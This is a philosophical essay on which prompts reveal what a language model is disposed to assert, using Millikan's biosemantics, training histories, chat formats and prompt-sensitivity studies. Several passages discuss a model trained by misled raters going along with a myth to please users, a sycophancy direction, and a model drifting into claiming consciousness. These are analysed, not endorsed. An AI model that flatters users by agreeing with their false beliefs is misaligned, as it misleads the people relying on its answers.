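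Normal conditions in this sense may be rare. Very few sperm reach an ovum, but the tail is for reaching one, because only sperm that did so left descendants. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Millikan also argued in that 1989 paper that "statistically normal" is too loose to fix content. A red face may come from sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, and none of these causes is unusual. Warning signals that a cautious animal gives when there is no danger are still warnings of danger.

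Millikan, in *A Bet With Peacocke*, clarifies the theory of "Biosemantics" with the dances that honey bees use to direct each other to nectar. Bees that follow a dance might find nectar because the wind blew them off course, or because they came across some on the way. Such accidents are irrelevant to what the dance means, even if they helped some ancestral bees. The explanation that covers most past successes starts from the fact that there was nectar at the spot the dance indicated, so the dance represents nectar at that spot.

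This gives Millikan an answer to Fodor. Fog doesn't change what a state is about, because the state's content comes from past successes, not present circumstances. The theory also doesn't seem to presuppose the meaning it is trying to explain, because it relies on an ordinary causal process in which some creatures leave more offspring than others.

We need to be careful in applying the theory to dispositions, though, because Millikan insists that a purpose is different from a disposition. A blind hoverfly still has the purpose of catching females, but it has no disposition to chase them. Similarly, a model could have the function of answering correctly and be disposed to answer wrongly. At most, then, we could use its training history to choose which prompts to test it on, and we would still have to look at the replies.

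Nectar at the indicated spot is a Normal condition for the success of a bee dance. By analogy, the truth of an answer would be a Normal condition for its being useful to a reader. If we considered a model's replies only when every Normal condition held, we would discard all its false answers and conclude that it is disposed to assert only truths. So we should borrow only the conditions on the model's input, which correspond to the fly's clear view of a passing female.

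### Does training count as selection?

Language models did not evolve by natural selection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises as a difficulty for evolutionary theories of content. It gets around the difficulty by drawing on Nicholas Shea, who relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements. Others relax them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, David Papineau appeals to learning and Fred Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection without copying anything, as long as it retains some things and not others.

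Garson's version fits language models best because developers usually adjust the weights of one model repeatedly, rather than breeding thousands of models and keeping the fittest. Internal patterns that lead to better scores tend to persist through these adjustments.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also hold that learning may be enough. They distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader tasks it performs by doing so. Describing the world accurately could be one of these tasks. Millikan similarly distinguishes the male hoverfly's immediate rule, which concerns a moving spot on his retina, from the more distant goal of catching a female.

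### Three histories of one model

If training confers functions, a present-day chatbot may have several histories that could do so.

Pre-training selects for the ability to continue documents. The prompts are the beginnings of texts, such as articles, lists of facts or pages of novels. The model succeeds when it gives a high probability to whatever came next, true or false. If an old book of trivia begins a sentence about the Great Wall, the successful continuation may be the myth that the wall is visible from space.

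Preference training selects for replies that people approve of. In the version that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, developers choose prompts that might draw out unwanted replies, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with only one true answer. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and workers rank them by norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers then train the language model to write replies that the second model predicts will rank highly. Because developers choose awkward prompts on purpose, this history may contain many of the loaded questions that an appeal to "good light" would exclude.

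Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a test. These prompts tend to be self-contained and explicit, because the program needs something definite to check. The score doesn't depend on whether a user would like the answer.

We can apply all three histories to the question about the Wall. As before, p is the claim that the Wall is not visible from the Moon, and the threshold is an assertion rate of 0.9. For users' questions, we keep the invented rates from the earlier example: 0.98 for neutral questions, 0.94 for rewordings, 0.60 when the user assumes the myth and 0.50 when the user disputes the answer. Suppose also that the model states p in 95% of its continuations of encyclopedia articles about the Wall, but only 10% of its continuations of lists of amazing facts.

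| History | Invented mixture of prompts | Assertion rate | Disposed to assert p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 50% unfinished encyclopedia articles, 50% unfinished lists of amazing facts | 0.525 | No |
| Preference training | 40% neutral, 20% reworded, 20% assuming the myth, 20% disputing the answer | 0.800 | No |
| Checkable answers | 100% neutral | 0.980 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row, and only the choice of history changes the verdict. The pre-training figure is also a questionable measure of assertion, because a model that completes a list of amazing facts may be imitating the list's author, much as it imitates Aristotle when asked to play him.

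Biologists face a similar choice when an organ changes its use. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but they use their flippers for swimming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith with the view that recent selection determines a thing's function. Applied to models, this view would favour the later stages of training over pre-training. That seems right for a chatbot, since people rarely use one to continue old trivia books. The view helps less with the choice between preference training and training on checkable answers, because a developer could run these in either order or mix them. It would be odd if what a model is disposed to assert about the Wall depended on which came last.

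One could avoid the choice by treating the functions as steps towards a single goal. Predicting tokens might be a means to writing replies that people approve of, and winning approval might be a means to getting things right. This works only if raters prefer true answers to false ones.

Even if everyone agreed on one history, Millikan's theory would identify only which conditions figure in the explanation of past successes. An assertion rate also depends on how much weight each condition should have. The table in effect uses the obvious weights, which are the frequencies of different prompts in training. But Millikan denies that frequency makes conditions Normal, so anyone who uses these weights needs a separate argument for them.

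### Prompts unlike anything in training

Users constantly write prompts that never appeared in training. If only prompts from training could be Normal, we could learn nothing about a model's dispositions from its answer to a question about a bridge that opened last week.

Millikan's theory allows a purpose to cover cases that have never come up before. To intercept a female, the hoverfly in effect takes the angle of her image on his retina, subtracts a tenth of its angular speed, and turns by the result plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees per second, the subtraction gives 50, and he should turn by 130 degrees. Millikan holds that he has the purpose of making this turn even if no hoverfly has ever faced those exact figures. Likewise, a rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if it is the first rat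 to do so. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every theory that bases functions on selection needs derived functions like these.

A new question can therefore be Normal if a general rule connects it with old ones, but several rules may fit the same history. If no user in training ever claimed to be an astronaut, "answer correctly" and "answer correctly unless the user claims to be an astronaut" both fit all the past successes.

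Millikan considers a similar rule for hoverflies, under which the fly stays put whenever the image moves at certain speeds. By chance, no ancestor ever met a female at those speeds. She rejects this rule because the exception doesn't help explain why the ancestors succeeded. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the fur, not its colour. By the same reasoning, prompts from self-described astronauts belong with the rest, and a model that gives way to them is failing at its function.

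The argument assumes that we can tell an exception from a simpler rule, as Millikan acknowledges. That assumption may be harder to make for language models. In a blog post revisiting their argument after it was published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal states may have partly or fully "alien" contents because its training was so unlike a human life. What looks to us like a rule with an exception might then be the simplest description of what training produced.

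Nonsense strings raise a different difficulty. Suppose a string of random symbols makes a model repeat the myth about the Wall. The string might be like an unfamiliar angle of approach or like the gust of wind. On Millikan's account, which one it is depends on whether the model produces the reply in the way it produced successful replies during training. Finding that out requires studying the inside of the model, not just reading the prompt. The theory therefore provides a test for Normal prompts but not a list that an ordinary analyst could use.

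### Truth or approval?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that training could give a model the function of asserting truths. Several philosophers have debated the related question of whether a model's internal states represent the world at all.

The published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions on a model's internal states. They must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. Text can supply the information indirectly, much as people who have never been near enriched uranium can think about it because others have told them about it. For the history of selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training after pre-training. If raters reward truthful replies, internal states that help to produce them persist for that reason, and a false reply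 is a failure. The model needn't be reliable for its states to have this function, since prey animals have states that function to detect predators, yet often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

They are more tentative about pre-training alone, where their best examples are games. A model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which helps it predict legal moves. This reasoning is harder to apply to the Great Wall, because the facts about the Wall don't constrain what people write in the way a board position constrains legal moves, and many people have repeated the myth.

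Other defenders of representation in language models give us less help in choosing prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that strong evidence supports the view that models represent the world, but they focus mainly on the models' internal activity, not the text. A model could represent the truth about the Wall internally and still assert the myth. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers cases in which a model's internal structure mirrors the structure of something in the world. The paper holds that mirroring is enough only if it plays the right role in the system, and concludes that models trained on text may well meet this standard.

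Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's account of public language to language models. On this account, words have functions of their own, which explain why speakers keep using them, so a model's sentences could be meaningful even if none of its internal states were. This helps explain what a reply means. But the relevant history is that of the words, which are much older than the model, so we can't use it to determine which prompts reveal the model's dispositions.

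The sceptics accept that models have a training history but doubt that it connects them to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that theories of this kind became credible as accounts of animals that had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model's connection to the world is secondhand, through human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that the people who supply the data and feedback can easily distort the truth before it reaches the model.

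An old dispute about rabbits shows what is at stake. Suppose that rabbits with a certain brain state freeze when they see a dog, and survive more often as a result. They also freeze when they see something that merely looks like a dog, so perhaps the state represents dog-look-alikes. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that it represents dogs, because dogs eat rabbits and avoiding the look-alikes contributed nothing to the rabbits' survival.

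That reply doesn't work for a model whose raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, because a false answer that convinces the rater earns as much reward as a true one. The successes therefore all involve approval but not always truth. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could argue that raters usually approve of true answers because they are true, so truth still helps explain most of the successes, as nectar does for the bees. That depends on how often raters know or check the facts. Bees that follow a dance find out whether it leads to nectar, whereas a rater can approve of a sentence about the Moon without looking anything up. Training that checks answers against stored ones is closer to the bees' case, provided the stored answers are correct.

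*Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that feedback based on people's preferences should make models better conversationalists before it makes their answers more responsive to the facts. The prediction comes from a philosophical account rather than a measurement, but it fits the worry about approval.

Millikan's theory even allows for training that defeats its own aim. Her rat might have fallen ill from an infection unrelated to the soap. It would still acquire the purpose of avoiding soap, though that wouldn't protect it from poison. If it had eaten corn instead, and corn was the only food available, the rat could starve by avoiding corn, as its learning mechanism was supposed to make it do.

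If raters believe that the Wall is visible from the Moon and mark down any reply that corrects them, the model could acquire the function of going along with the myth whenever a user assumes it. Prompts from believers would then be Normal, because they help explain past rewards, and agreeing would be a success. An analyst could not dismiss the flattering answers as distortions, because, given this history, producing them would be the model's function.

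The obvious defence is that the developers told the raters to reward honesty. Fodor objected to a similar move in theories of learning. Dretske had suggested that a training period fixes what a pupil's mental state is about, so if a fox triggers the "dog" state after training, the pupil has made a mistake. Fodor replied that the fox would also have triggered the state if the pupil had seen it just before training ended. The training seems to fit "dog or fox" as well as "dog", unless we add that the teacher meant the pupil to learn about dogs. Fodor also complained that learning has no clear end, but this is less of a problem for a model, since developers fix the weights of each version before they release it.

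Appealing to the teacher's intentions is circular if the aim is to explain where meaning comes from, but not if we only want to choose prompts, because developers' intentions are as legitimate a guide as any other. Once we use those intentions to overrule what training rewarded, however, we are no longer relying on the training history to settle which conditions are normal.

### Use instead of history

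The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to leave history out altogether. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's causal history.) AI systems are artefacts, and on this account a system has a function if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

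Each part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to the whole, whether or not anyone understands that contribution. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because the structures helped the concrete do what its builders wanted. The proposal also allows for error, since a part that fails to make its contribution is malfunctioning.

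*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues mainly that researchers who attribute representations to a model usually want to predict its failures in the tasks for which people now use it. What training once stabilised may be irrelevant to that aim. The same argument applies to assertions. Someone who relies on a chatbot for facts about the Great Wall has little reason to care that it was once trained to complete books of trivia, except insofar as that explains its mistakes.

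The purpose of deployment gives a plausible answer to the case of the misled raters. If the company deploys the chatbot to inform people, agreeing with the myth is a failure, however well it scored in training. But different deployers can use the same model for different purposes, just as a column of mercury can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. A publisher may use it to write fiction, while a museum uses it to answer visitors' questions. The most widely shared purpose of a general-purpose chatbot is to reply to people in conversation, which suggests looking for its normal prompts in the format that developers built for conversation.

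## Is the default chat format the right reference?

People who ask a chatbot a question see only their own words, but the model usually receives more than that. If the question is "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?", the prompt could take any of these forms:

1. **Bare text.** The prompt is the question and nothing else, and the model continues from the question mark.
2. **A chat template.** A marker opens the user's turn. The question follows, then a marker that closes the turn and another that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.
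3. **A template with a system prompt.** A block of instructions comes first, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the question directly and concisely." The rest is the same as in the second form.

The default chat format is the second or third form, depending on the product. Bare text has a drawback as a test of assertion, because nothing in it shows who speaks next. Given only a question, a model might continue with four possible answers, as in a multiple-choice exam, or with another trivia question. The template marks the next words as the assistant's reply.

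### Reasons to start from the default

Developers post-train a chat model on dialogues in its own template, so a question in that template is the kind of prompt it learned to answer. This appeal to training claims less than Millikan's, since it concerns only the format and not what the model is for. Hugging Face warns that models do drastically worse with the wrong markers, which supports the appeal. Testing a chat model without its template may therefore make it look worse than it is under normal conditions.

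Tests in the default format are also reproducible, at least for open-weight models, because a researcher can publish the exact text and sampling settings, and others can download the model and run the same test. The choice of format passes the check that Hauska's objection suggested, too, because we can identify prompts in the default format without seeing any replies.

### What models write without a template

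In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) prompted 16 open-weight models without the chat template, using 36 short openings with no subject matter, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They collected 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each model, 256,000 in all, and had a language model label each by topic.

Model families differed in what they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models wrote literature most often (9.1%), and Qwen models produced many multiple-choice exam questions. When Kwon and Zou put the same kind of opening inside a template, the models often just asked what the user wanted.

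The template also affected the answers when the request was clear. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, models also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

Several of Kwon and Zou's results count against the view that bare text, without the chat template, shows the model as it really is. Article-style openings such as "This article presents," drew more medicine and biology, while conversational openings drew more mathematics and programming, so a bare prompt also steers the model. Removing the template doesn't remove the effects of post-training. Some texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and in more than a quarter of these repetitive texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS, the phrase included polite chatbot talk such as "let me know".

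The topics a model brings up are also a poor guide to what it says when asked. GPT-OSS models wrote about law in less than 0.2% of their texts, yet Kwon and Zou note that they aren't necessarily worse than the others on tests of legal knowledge. The study measures topics rather than assertions, so we can't tell from it whether the template changes any answer about the Wall. But the metaphors show that the template can change a reply's content as well as its format.

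### One model, many defaults

The argument for using the template doesn't extend to every system prompt that might go inside it. The system prompt can differ between a developer's app and its API, and operators, the companies that build products on a model, write their own. The same weights therefore have many defaults, any of which can change without any change to the model. If the default determined what a model is disposed to assert, a company could change that disposition just by editing the instructions, which would be like making a glass less fragile by packing it differently.

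A short system prompt can make a large difference. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short phrases about public institutions, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. They gave the phrases to seven models in English and Chinese under three conditions: no system prompt, the "helpful assistant" prompt quoted above, and the instruction "Give only one answer: state your single best response." An annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded which country or region each one assumed. The table shows the share of replies that assumed only one.

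| System prompt | US-developed models | China-developed models |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 37.1% | 44.4% |
| Helpful assistant | 38.3% | 34.7% |
| Single answer | 75.6% | 71.7% |

None of the system prompts mentions a country, so the jump in the last row comes from the demand for one answer. The language of the question influenced which country the models chose. Under the single-answer prompt, 74.5% of replies to English questions assumed the United States and 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions assumed China. All seven models showed the same tendency under every condition.

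The "helpful assistant" prompt also changed some replies, even though it sounds neutral. When China-developed models received English questions with no added system prompt, 61.1% of their replies compared several countries and 13.3% gave only general principles. With the "helpful assistant" prompt, the share comparing countries fell to 26.7% and the share giving only general principles rose to 52.2%.

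The single-answer prompt may have revealed a leaning that the models' usual caution masks, or it may have produced answers that they have no general tendency to give. When US-developed models answered English questions with no added system prompt, 95.9% of the replies that settled on one country chose the United States. Under the single-answer prompt the figure fell to 75.9%, because replies about countries other than the United States and China rose from 0.8% to 21.2% of the total. The prompt therefore did more than amplify the leaning that was already visible, so simple unmasking doesn't fit these results well. However, the totals can't rule out that the models leaned towards those other countries on certain topics all along.

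These figures measure what a reply presupposes, not whether a model asserts or denies a particular claim. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the phrases are also much shorter than most real requests for help. The labels seem fairly dependable, since a second person relabelled 150 of the replies and agreed with the original label on 125.

Their first condition shows a weakness in the argument from reproducibility. They ran three of the models on their own machines but used the other four through the developers' APIs, which may add instructions that customers can't see. So a researcher who adds no instructions to a commercial model may still not know the whole prompt.

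### A deployed prompt and a generic one

Operators sometimes train a model further for their own product, which ties the model more closely to one prompt. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a system built at PayPal that reads about a planned change to a product or policy and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They scored each recommendation against what happened in a real case. In one small comparison, they gave three models the same 11 cases under both their product's prompt and a generic one.

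With the product's prompt, the models got between six and eight cases right. With the generic prompt, their accuracy fell sharply, mainly because they gave answers, such as "delay_release", that were not among the five permitted labels. One model that Khedar and colleagues had trained for the product went from eight correct answers to zero.

Eleven cases are enough to show that a swing this large can happen. If the two prompts were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all eight cases on which they differed is 1 in 128. But this was the most extreme of the three models, and eleven cases are too few to estimate how large the effect usually is. They are even weaker evidence about assertion, because a model that writes "delay_release" instead of "delay" may be recommending the same thing. The result is a reason to test a model in the format it was built for, and to check whether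 a change in score reflects a change in what the model asserts.

A larger test in the same paper shows that the deployed prompt can be a poor reference as well. Khedar and colleagues gave three leading commercial models 50 cases, first with the deployed prompt and then with an added passage that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. The passage raised the models' accuracy by 24 to 34 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 recommended "mitigate" in 36 cases without the passage and in 16 with it. Some of the earlier recommendations may have reflected a different view of the case, and others only a different understanding of the word. If we had treated the deployed prompt as normal, we might have concluded that the model was strongly disposed to recommend mitigation, when much of that tendency came from an unclear question.

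### What has the disposition?

A system prompt, like the fan on Kroll's processor, may be one of the model's circumstances or part of the thing we are describing. The disposition to assert could belong to at least four different things, and each implies a different set of prompts.

| What has the disposition | What we hold fixed | What we vary |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers set by training | The entire prompt |
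| A product | The weights, the template and the system prompt | The user's messages and the replies so far |
| A persona, such as the Assistant | The weights and the character | Any part of the prompt, as long as the character stays the same |
| One conversation | The weights and all the text so far | The next message |

People who disagree about a model's dispositions may therefore simply be describing different things.

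The philosopher David Chalmers has considered the closely related question of what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, on the Simons Foundation's website, he argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a thread.

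*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his three reasons for rejecting the model itself. A model is an abstract function that may not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. These reasons are weaker if we are only looking for something with dispositions. We can ask what a function would return if somebody ran it, and a glass can be fragile for a century without changing. On Lewis's analysis, the same weights can also have opposite dispositions for different prompts without contradiction.

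Hardware is a worse candidate. Successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and one server handles many conversations at once. The blog post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though machines around the world keep track of it. Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on mechanical matters like these and neglects phenomenology, the study of experience. The mechanics are more useful for our purpose because they determine which text and weights produce the next reply.

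#### Conversations

A conversation can have dispositions that a fresh copy of the same model lacks. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They asked the model ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the model's stored internal record of its earlier replies towards the usual assistant character, without changing the text. When they asked again, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

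The result is preliminary and comes from one model and one conversation. It suggests that a model's earlier replies influence its later assertions partly through these stored states. In ordinary use, the model computes the states from the text, so the complete prompt still adequately describes the conditions.

When a service switches models halfway through a conversation, Chalmers counts a single thread, while his critics Beckmann and Butlin count two minds, because the second model inherits the transcript but has to build its own internal states from it. We don't need to settle this, since even a single thread can lose one disposition and gain another. On either view, the answer to a question about the Wall after the switch depends on the new weights.

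If we want to know what a chatbot will say next to a particular user, we should consider that user's conversation. But one conversation is too narrow if we want to know what the chatbot tells people about the Wall, because that question covers many conversations, most of which haven't started yet.

#### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a mind might instead belong to a persona, a stable character with its own values and traits. On one version of this view, the same Assistant appears in every conversation where the model adopts that character. People talk in much this way when they report what "Claude" or "ChatGPT" thinks.

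It would also give us a principled way to choose prompts, since we would count only those to which the Assistant replies. We might be able to check this without reading the answers. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Christina Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In that activity, the roles differed mainly along one line, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. An analyst could leave out any prompt that moved the model too far towards the ghost end, whatever the model then said about the Wall.

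How far is too far depends on whether personas have natural boundaries, which Beckmann and Butlin offer only as a hypothesis with partial support. Even with clear boundaries, the test would still allow many loaded questions, because a user who assumes the myth is probably still talking to the Assistant. Researchers have found an internal direction that corresponds to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. If an insistent user pushes the model in that direction, we would have to decide whether a new character is speaking or the same one has become more compliant.

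#### Products

The default format fits best when describing a product. If a museum's chatbot always runs with the museum's instructions, those instructions are part of the chatbot, and testing it without them would be testing something else. Changing the instructions changes the product but not the model. The result applies to only one version of the product, so a report should state the date and, where possible, the system prompt.

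To support a claim about the weights, an analyst should try several system prompts, including bland ones that seem to make no difference, because any one prompt is a single example of the conditions in which the weights might operate. In both cases, the analyst must also choose the user's wording, since people can ask in many ways whether the Wall is visible from the Moon.

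## How much do answers change with wording and format?

We would expect a model to give the same answer to "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" and "can u see the great wall from the moon". Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Early studies found an alarming amount of it. Later studies traced much of the effect to how researchers scored the replies, but some of it remains.

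### Equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, treated a prompt as a form with blanks, such as "Passage: … Answer: …". They wrote rules for varying the capital letters, punctuation, spacing and numbering of such a form while keeping its words. For each of 53 classification tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured a model's accuracy under each. The prompts also contained one or five solved examples. The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats:

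Spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, over the formats sampled

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but it reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In one example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In a larger search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A spread measures only the gap between two extremes, so it can be large even if nearly all formats give similar results. Testing more formats can widen the spread but can't narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. They also found that a format suited to one model might not suit another, so we can't define the normal format as the one that works best for every model.

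### Correct answers that the scoring missed

For most of these results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers and took the most probable one as its choice. Other researchers let the model write a reply, then use a program to search it for an answer in a fixed form. Either method can miss a correct answer that the model would word differently.

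In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) using 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in how they worded the instructions, labelled the options and asked for an answer. Hua and colleagues scored the replies by the usual rules and then with a model judge, a second language model that received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

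On a set of school science questions, rule-based scoring gave Google's Gemma-2 an accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically lie from their average, was 28 percentage points with the rules and half a point with the model judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. On mathematics problems, where the rules could already match equivalent expressions, the judge made little difference.

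The models in this study were newer than LLaMA-2, and most of the earlier models had not been trained to follow instructions. So we can't tell how much of the original 76-point spread would have remained if a judge had scored the answers. But the result shows that scores can vary widely without any change in the content of a model's answers.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, separates the effect of format on accuracy from its effect on whether a scoring program can find the answer. He placed the same questions in five "wrappers", which are instructions about the form of the answer, such as plain text or JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. His Format Sensitivity Index is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across the wrappers. His Parseability Sensitivity Index is the same difference for the share of replies in which the program can find an answer.

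Averaged over seven benchmarks, the Format Sensitivity Index was 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.763 for Microsoft's Phi-4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phi-4's parseability index was higher still, at 0.969. With the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with formatting marks that the instructions prohibited. The program found an answer in only 2.8% of its replies and scored its accuracy at 0.7%. Some wrappers did raise accuracy when the program could already read most replies, so format failures don't explain all of the differences in accuracy. Mehta also cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which left little room for an answer when a model began with formatting marks or an explanation.

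### Format failures, changed answers and changed questions

Researchers use "sensitivity" for at least three things, which have different consequences for what a model is disposed to assert.

| What happens | Example | Does the model contradict itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Format failure | The instructions allow only "yes" or "no". The model explains correctly that nobody can see the Wall from the Moon, and the program finds no valid answer. | No |
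| Changed answer | The model says "no" to one wording and "yes" to another with the same meaning. | Yes |
| Changed question | The model says "no" about the Moon but "possibly" about a spacecraft in low orbit. | No |

When rewording a prompt changes the model's answer, the assertion rate for the claim falls. A format failure usually doesn't lower the rate, because the model has asserted the same thing in a form that a program couldn't read. But if the reply never reaches an answer, perhaps because a token limit cut it off, the model has asserted nothing. If the new wording asks a different question, the model has two dispositions, one for each question, and an analyst should not average them.

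Random variation between runs can also look like sensitivity to wording. Mehta ran every prompt five times, and in 42% of cases the five runs produced more than one answer. Before attributing a change to the wording, researchers need to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

### Stable averages

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides recent evidence of stability. The LSAT is a multiple-choice admission test for American law schools. Ku gave eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, 1,037 questions from past tests under three conditions. Ku added no system prompt in the first, cast the model as an expert LSAT instructor and prescribed a method of working in the second, and told it to reply with a single letter in the third.

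The five strongest models scored between 96.5% and 98.8% in every condition. They included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

A standard significance test cannot establish that prompts make no difference. It checks whether the observed difference is too large to be explained by chance, and a small or noisy sample can fail that check even when a real difference exists. Ku therefore also used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming a true difference of at least two percentage points. The conditions count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

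GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of these comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed eight. Two much smaller models passed none, although their average scores barely changed. One of them scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%, but its answers were so erratic that the true difference could have been larger.

Ku changed the instructions around each question and, in a separate test, the order of the options, but did not reword the questions themselves. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of system prompts and answer formats than about the effects of rewording.

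### Unstable answers behind stable averages

Accuracy on a benchmark is also a different quantity from an assertion rate. Accuracy averages over many questions under one prompt format, whereas an assertion rate averages over many prompts for one claim. Suppose we test two claims with two wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Assertion rate for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X**, claim 1 | Asserts | Asserts | 100% |
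| **Model X**, claim 2 | Doesn't assert | Doesn't assert | 0% |
| **Model Y**, claim 1 | Asserts | Doesn't assert | 50% |
| **Model Y**, claim 2 | Doesn't assert | Asserts | 50% |

If both claims are true, each model is 50% accurate under either wording. Model X gives the same answers under both wordings, while Model Y changes its answer about both claims.

When a model's accuracy stays very high, few of its answers can have changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the LSAT questions wrong in one condition and 1.4% in another, so at most 2.6% of its answers can have changed in this way. Many more can change when accuracy is lower. When Ku shuffled the answer options, one small model's accuracy went from 56.7% to 57.5%, but 308 of its 1,037 answers changed between right and wrong. Much of this was probably chance, since the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of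 the questions when Ku repeated them unchanged. After the shuffle, five of GPT-5's answers changed between right and wrong.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked for this kind of instability under rewording. They gave 13 models questions from four benchmarks and paraphrases written by another model. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, to remove random variation from sampling. They checked the paraphrases with a model judge and a program that tests whether two sentences imply each other. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and paraphrases, and judged that 92–98% of the pairs asked exactly the same thing.

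Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. Faghih and colleagues then calculated a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all the wordings. It reached 23% for some of the smaller models. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 13.9% on a set of obscure factual questions. Its score barely changed, from 38.3% with the original wording to 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common result, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. On school mathematics problems, where it scored 94%, its mismatch rate was 3.1%.

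These figures come closer to measuring dispositions to assert, but not every mismatch is a contradiction. Answers to factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so it counts as a mismatch when a model gives a wrong date under one wording and answers "I don't know" under another. What the model asserts has changed, but less than if it had given two different dates. The scoring also misses some contradictions, because two different wrong dates both count as "incorrect".

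GPT-4.1's results suggest that wording matters most when a model has to guess, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. If so, a model may have a stable disposition to assert well-known facts about the Wall but none to assert any particular date for the repair of an obscure watchtower. In the same study, larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and letting the models reason first also improved consistency, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

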